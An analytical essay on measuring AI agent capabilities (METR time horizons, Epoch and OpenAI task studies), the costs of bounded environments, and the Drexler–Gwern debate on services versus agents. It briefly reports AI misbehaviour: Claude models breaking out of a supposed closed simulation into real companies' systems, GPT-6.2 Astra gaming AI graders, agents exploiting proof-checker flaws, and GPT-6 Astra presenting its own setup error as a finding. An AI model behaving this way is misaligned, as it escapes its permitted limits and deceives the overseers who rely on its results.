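Most work has no kernel. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress on longer tasks by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write such a curve is

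$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

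A model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 27 hours, which doesn't necessarily mean it can be left alone for that long. If $\beta$ is 1, it completes 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. A 50% success rate is fine where a checker catches the failures, but much less useful where nobody will notice them.

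### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, though models started from a lower level. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

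According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. Models seem to be improving either way, but it is hard to estimate a doubling time from a judgement like this. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

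The research group Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October. Employees graded each piece of work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

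Grading a model against a list of requirements can overstate its ability. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It completed most of the steps but reached a badly wrong conclusion, presenting these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer drew a simple one.

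Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the contractor standard in analysing a data centre (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it hard to replace a human judge with a model.

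### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The METR and Epoch results could be read as showing that agents excel wherever a computer can check their work and struggle everywhere else. One plausible reason, given in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, is that checkable tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, so progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much.

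But the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Epoch's tasks depend on knowing its style, its earlier projects and what its readers care about, so a skilled outsider might fail some of them too. The standards also differ, because a program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for an employer to accept.

OpenAI's figures on its own research further complicate the simple explanation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded in an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones between August and October 2026, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. Software is easier to test than a memo, so if checkability alone determined success, agents would do better on the software tasks.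 Large software systems may contain more hidden connections, or people may be more willing to accept an adequate memo than an adequate server.

Task length doesn't fully explain completion rates either. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length lowered the completion rate by only 11 points, while changing the kind of work could lower it by more than 50. In March, the rates for the same two lengths were 23% and 13%.

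The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. He calculates that agents have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments. He finds that estimates based on METR's method are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

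Some of this difference arises because METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the task. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied at OpenAI, a gap of about 3.3 times would remain. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't transfer directly to an office, but his figures don't show that a lack of checkable answers is the cause.

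A fairer experiment would change only the feedback. Researchers could let one group of agents run automatic tests as they worked, hide the tests from another group given the same task, and mark both groups' work in the same way. The difference in marks would show how much the tests helped during the work, but not how much similar tests had already helped in training.

### What restriction costs

A simplified environment, whether for a dishwasher or a language model, usually needs people to prepare it and to deal with whatever it leaves out. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra very useful when people can set up the situation so that "wisdom is not needed". Someone must then supply the wisdom by writing precise instructions, choosing the data and deciding what counts as success.

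Suppose a task takes a person four hours. An agent can do it almost instantly, but the person spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time is

$$0.5 + 1 + 0.54 \times 4 = 3.66 \text{ hours},$$

which saves only about 20 minutes. An automatic checker that took over the hour of checking would save another hour, four times as much in total, with exactly the same agent. This may be why people find agents so much more useful for some kinds of work than for others.

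The people who handle exceptions also have to be available when exceptions occur. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that replies were slow. Cars stood still in traffic, and the company paused the service.

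If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours, about eight workers are busy at any time. If a power cut means every car needs that help every ten minutes, the company needs a hundred workers. A small staff can handle exceptions that arrive one at a time, but the events that push an agent outside its normal conditions often affect the whole fleet at once.

An agent can also fail by following a rule that works well inside the boundary. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because it hadn't recognised that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business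 in 2024.

Designers are sometimes wrong about where an environment's boundary is. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests had been told they were in a closed simulation. Telling an agent that its environment is closed doesn't prevent it from leaving. A computer with no network connection gives much better protection, because it works even if the agent is mistaken about where it is or ignores its instructions.

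### Many bounded services or a few broad agents?

People may remove even a well-built boundary if everyone would earn more without it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become extremely capable without anyone building a single agent with broad, long-term goals. He expected a growing collection of AI services instead. Each would have a defined task and limited time and resources, and would stop once it had delivered its result.

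A system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler pointed out that a good translation system needs to know a great deal about the world, even though it only has to produce a translation. Developing new AI systems could also be a set of services, so the range of services could keep growing until it covered nearly everything people wanted done. People could test each service separately, ask several systems for competing designs, and choose between those designs.

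The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had already argued for a different outcome in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern disputed the idea that AI could safely be limited to giving advice while people made the decisions. One problem is speed, because a trading program that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to one that didn't.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to do next, including which data to look at and how long to think. Suppose a machine has a million speed settings and fails above one of them. A program that picks its own tests can try the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat, finding the exact limit in 20 tests. A program that only receives the results of tests at random settings would need roughly a million.

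Drexler's best reply is that neither advantage requires a wide scope. The trading program can act without approval but trade in only one market with a fixed amount of money. The testing program can choose every experiment but work on only one machine and stop when it finds the limit. Gwern's argument is strong against systems that can't act at all but much weaker against systems that act freely within a bounded task.

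A supporter of Gwern could answer that errors add up when a job is split among many services. If a job passes through ten services that each get their part right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds only 60% of the time. Something has to check the final result, work out which part went wrong and send it back, which requires understanding the purpose of the whole job. A company that gives this role to an AI will probably beat one that waits for a human manager, and its collection of services would then include a broad agent that directs the others. Drexler could still limit that agent to one job at a time, but a customer with many related jobs will have a reason to ask for an agent that handles several together.

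So far, spending fits Gwern's prediction better than Drexler's. TechRadar reports that the median daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October, and the heaviest users spent far more. These agents do many kinds of work, but people still assign the tasks, most of which last hours rather than months, and supply much of the judgement. In that respect, the arrangement also resembles Drexler's services. It may last because people prefer it, or only because agents aren't yet reliable enough to work alone. The rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours suggests that the second reason is weakening.

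### When other agents won't leave the environment alone

Competition can also make an environment harder while the agent's job stays the same. A spam filter has a very narrow task, but spammers read about new filters and change their messages. If 5% of the cases an agent can handle become unfamiliar each year, about 60% remain after ten years. An agent that began with a 90% success rate and never changed would then succeed about 54% of the time. The growth of everyone's computing power, which Javed and Sutton emphasise, would probably speed up this decline.

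Physical boundaries have the same weakness. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The streets and the software had not changed, but the cars were now driving among people who wanted to stop them.

No protesters interfere with a proof checker, but the agent itself may try to exploit it. An agent rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for flaws in the checker or loopholes in the statement of a theorem. thezvi describes a similar problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. The proof checker Lean is much harder to fool than an AI grader because its kernel is small and other programs can recheck its proofs. After fixing a flaw in Lean, users can also rerun every old proof, whereas nobody can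 rerun a city's past traffic.

Some machines have stayed inside their simplified environments for generations. Lifts once had human operators, but nearly every tall building now has automatic ones. The shaft keeps out weather, traffic and pedestrians, and the doors won't normally open unless a car is there. One owner controls all of it, and no competitor gains by making the shaft harder to travel through. No single owner controls email, and spammers gain by getting past spam filters, so the designers of those filters have to keep improving them even if the filters' job never expands.
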